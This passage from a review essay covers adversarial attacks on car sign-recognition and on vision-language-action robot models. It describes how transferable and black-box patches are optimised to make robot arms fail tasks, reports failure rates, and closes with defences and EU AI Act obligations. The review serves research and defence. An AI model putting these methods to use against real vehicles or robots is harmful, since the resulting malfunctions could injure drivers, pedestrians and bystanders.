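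The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with under four seconds at 30 mph, so it had several times as many chances to detect and store the sign. The attacks might succeed more often in ordinary traffic. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

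The study measured what the display showed, not whether a car braked or sped up. A stop sign missing from the display matters most to a driver who relies on the display, or to a car that acts on the signs it recognises.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and outputs a robot's movements, so an error in its output can directly change what the robot does. Most of the attacks below were tested in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm completes household tasks. They use patches, which are small printed squares whose pixels can be changed by any amount.

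Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, made a patch on OpenVLA, a public model, and used it against other models built on OpenVLA. The main part of the attack pushes the substitute's image features away from their values without the patch. It does not need to know the correct movement. Each round of training has two stages:

1. Keep the patch fixed and find a faint change to the rest of the input that weakens the patch's effect on the features.
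2. Keep that change fixed and improve the patch until it works anyway, while varying its position and angle.

The first stage imitates a hardened substitute model without the computation that adversarial training requires. Two further loss terms make the model attend to the patch and make the patch's features resemble those of action words such as "put" or "open".

To explain why the patch should transfer, Lu and colleagues assume that the target's features are roughly a matrix A times the substitute's. If the patch moves the substitute's features by Δz and the target's by Δg, then

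‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ε_E

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and ε_E is the largest error in the approximation. The bound is useful only if σ_min(A) is well above zero and ε_E is small. A linear map explained only 65% of the variation in the target's features, so ε_E could be large, and the experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made their patch using FastWAM, a substitute model that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The patch is 25 centimetres wide and lies under the object the robot has to move. They trained it to disturb the features FastWAM uses to calculate the robot's next movements. The simulator supplies the camera settings, the depth of the scene and the positions of the objects, which an attacker in a real room would have to measure.

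The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has a black-box version that needs no gradients. The attacker shows the model many candidate patches and reads only the movements it predicts. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, generates the candidates so that the patch looks like an ordinary image. The diffusion model also narrows the search, much as the autoencoder did in *AutoZOOM*.

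The table shows the share of simulated tasks that the robot failed. As a control, Liu and colleagues used a random pattern, and Han and colleagues used an ordinary picture.

| Patch made with | Target | No patch | Control patch | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulator images (Lu) | OpenVLA-oft-w | 1.8% | – | 94.3% |
| OpenVLA, simulator images (Lu) | OpenVLA-oft | 3.0% | – | 56.5% |
| OpenVLA, real footage (Lu) | OpenVLA-oft-w | 1.8% | – | 59.8% |
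| OpenVLA, real footage (Lu) | OpenVLA-oft | 3.0% | – | 38.5% |
| FastWAM (Liu) | LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.8% | 63.3% |
| Queries to OpenVLA, simulator version (Han) | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% |
| Queries to OpenVLA, real-footage version (Han) | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 79.3% |

Lu and colleagues call their real-footage results "physical", but the failure rates without a patch are identical to those in the simulator. The label appears to describe the footage used to train the substitute, and the robot still operated in simulation. Han and colleagues use the label the same way for the results in the last row.

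The 94% failure rate comes from a target built directly on the substitute. When Liu and colleagues tested Lu and colleagues' method against LaWAM, the robot failed only 19% of its tasks. The patch's placement and other details may have differed, but the gap suggests that a close relationship between substitute and target accounts for much of the 94%. A manufacturer that adapts a public model creates that relationship, because an attacker can use the same public model as the substitute.

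On FastWAM itself, a random control pattern under the object raised the failure rate from 4.5% to 37.8%, so a robot may fail simply because something unfamiliar lies on the table. LaWAM was much less sensitive to the random pattern, and the attack raised its failure rate by 55 percentage points more than the pattern did. Lu and colleagues' main comparison has no such control, though most of the older adversarial patches they tested did much less damage.

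Han and colleagues report an "attack success rate" for making the arm perform a chosen movement, but the figure almost certainly counts failed tasks. With no patch it is 23.5%, which adds up to exactly 100% with OpenVLA's usual success rate of 76.5%, as reported by Lu and colleagues. An ordinary picture produces 39.5%, and the attack produces 46.5 points more. A simpler query attack, adapted from the NES method of Ilyas and colleagues, reached 42.3%, hardly more than the ordinary picture.

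Han and colleagues' attack takes 200 steps, and at each step it uses one query for every camera image on which it tries each candidate. With ten candidates per step and eight images, for example, it would use 16,000 queries, ten times SemiAdv's largest query budget. However, the attacker makes one patch for many scenes.

Han and colleagues also printed a patch and placed it in view of a real Franka arm with a single fixed camera. They report that the patch repeatedly produced the behaviour they intended. This is the most direct evidence here that such a patch can affect a physical robot, although a fixed camera makes the attack easier than a moving one would.

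*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) wraps an adversarial pattern around a sphere in the robot's workspace and optimises it using only the model's outputs. *SEBA* attacks agents that learned by trial and error to act from images. It trains one network to estimate how much reward the agent will collect under attack and another to simulate what happens next, so the attacker needs fewer real queries. It makes almost invisible changes to the agent's input, so using it on a real robot would require access to the camera's data.

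For the attacks by Lu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the unlabelled images would most naturally be robot footage without a record of the correct movements. Their feature losses only compare a scene with the patch to the same scene without it, so they don't require that record. But both teams took their scenes from standard robot datasets, and the substitute models had been trained on recorded movements. Neither experiment shows how much an attacker would gain by collecting extra footage.

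### What changes for the defender

A model on board a robot or car doesn't answer queries over the internet, so an outsider can't use it to label images as they could with a cloud service. But an attacker can buy or rent the same product and query that copy without the manufacturer seeing the queries. Rate limits, proof of work and detectors of similar queries then offer no protection.

Getting answers from a car can be slow. The cars that Wang and colleagues tested showed a speed limit only after passing the sign, so each answer required a drive. The 42 runs for each car took over two hours, including the time to change signs. At that rate, the 1,600 answers for SemiAdv's largest budget would take at least 76 hours, which is still possible. The attack would be much quicker on a robot that immediately reports what it sees.

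An attacker who owns the device can also try to copy the model from its memory. If that works, the attack becomes white-box. The same weights may also run on every unit with that software. Encryption and protected hardware make copying harder. Wang and colleagues relied on transfer because, they state, there is so far no generally effective way to reverse-engineer commercial sign-recognition systems.

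Attacks are easier when a robot uses a shared public network. The iCub used a public ImageNet network, and OpenVLA combines two public image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. An attacker can download these and look for perturbations that disrupt their features, as dSVA does with similar encoders. Retraining the encoder for the robot may weaken such an attack, but Lu and colleagues found that a patch can still work after further training of the whole model. Manufacturers should therefore test against attacks made on the original public model.

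More sensors help if the attack cannot affect them all in the same way. A second camera may see the same patch, and Liu and colleagues optimised their patch for two camera views. A laser scanner measures shape, so printed colours would not mislead it, but it cannot read a speed limit. A map could show where to expect a stop sign, but not a temporary one. Wang and colleagues found 13 car brands that offered sign recognition, and no evidence that 12 of them combined the camera with another source of information.

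The defender also has to decide what the machine does when it is unsure. The iCub can ask a person, and a warehouse arm can usually stop, but stopping may be dangerous for a car on a motorway. An attacker can also exploit this fallback to make the machine stop repeatedly, which may be all they want. Having the machine remember signs involves a similar trade-off, since it protects real signs from being hidden but makes false ones persist longer.

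### What EU law asks

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, it requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It does not set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a test. A manufacturer that tested only small changes to stored images would learn little about how its robot responds to a printed patch.

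Article 15 applies to high-risk AI. Under the 2024 text, a robot's AI counts as high-risk mainly when it is a safety component and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Cars fall under separate EU approval rules, so Article 15 does not bind their makers directly, although the Act obliges the European Commission to take the article's requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. The EU has since amended the Act and its timetable, so a robot manufacturer needs the current consolidated text to find out whether and when the duty applies to its product.
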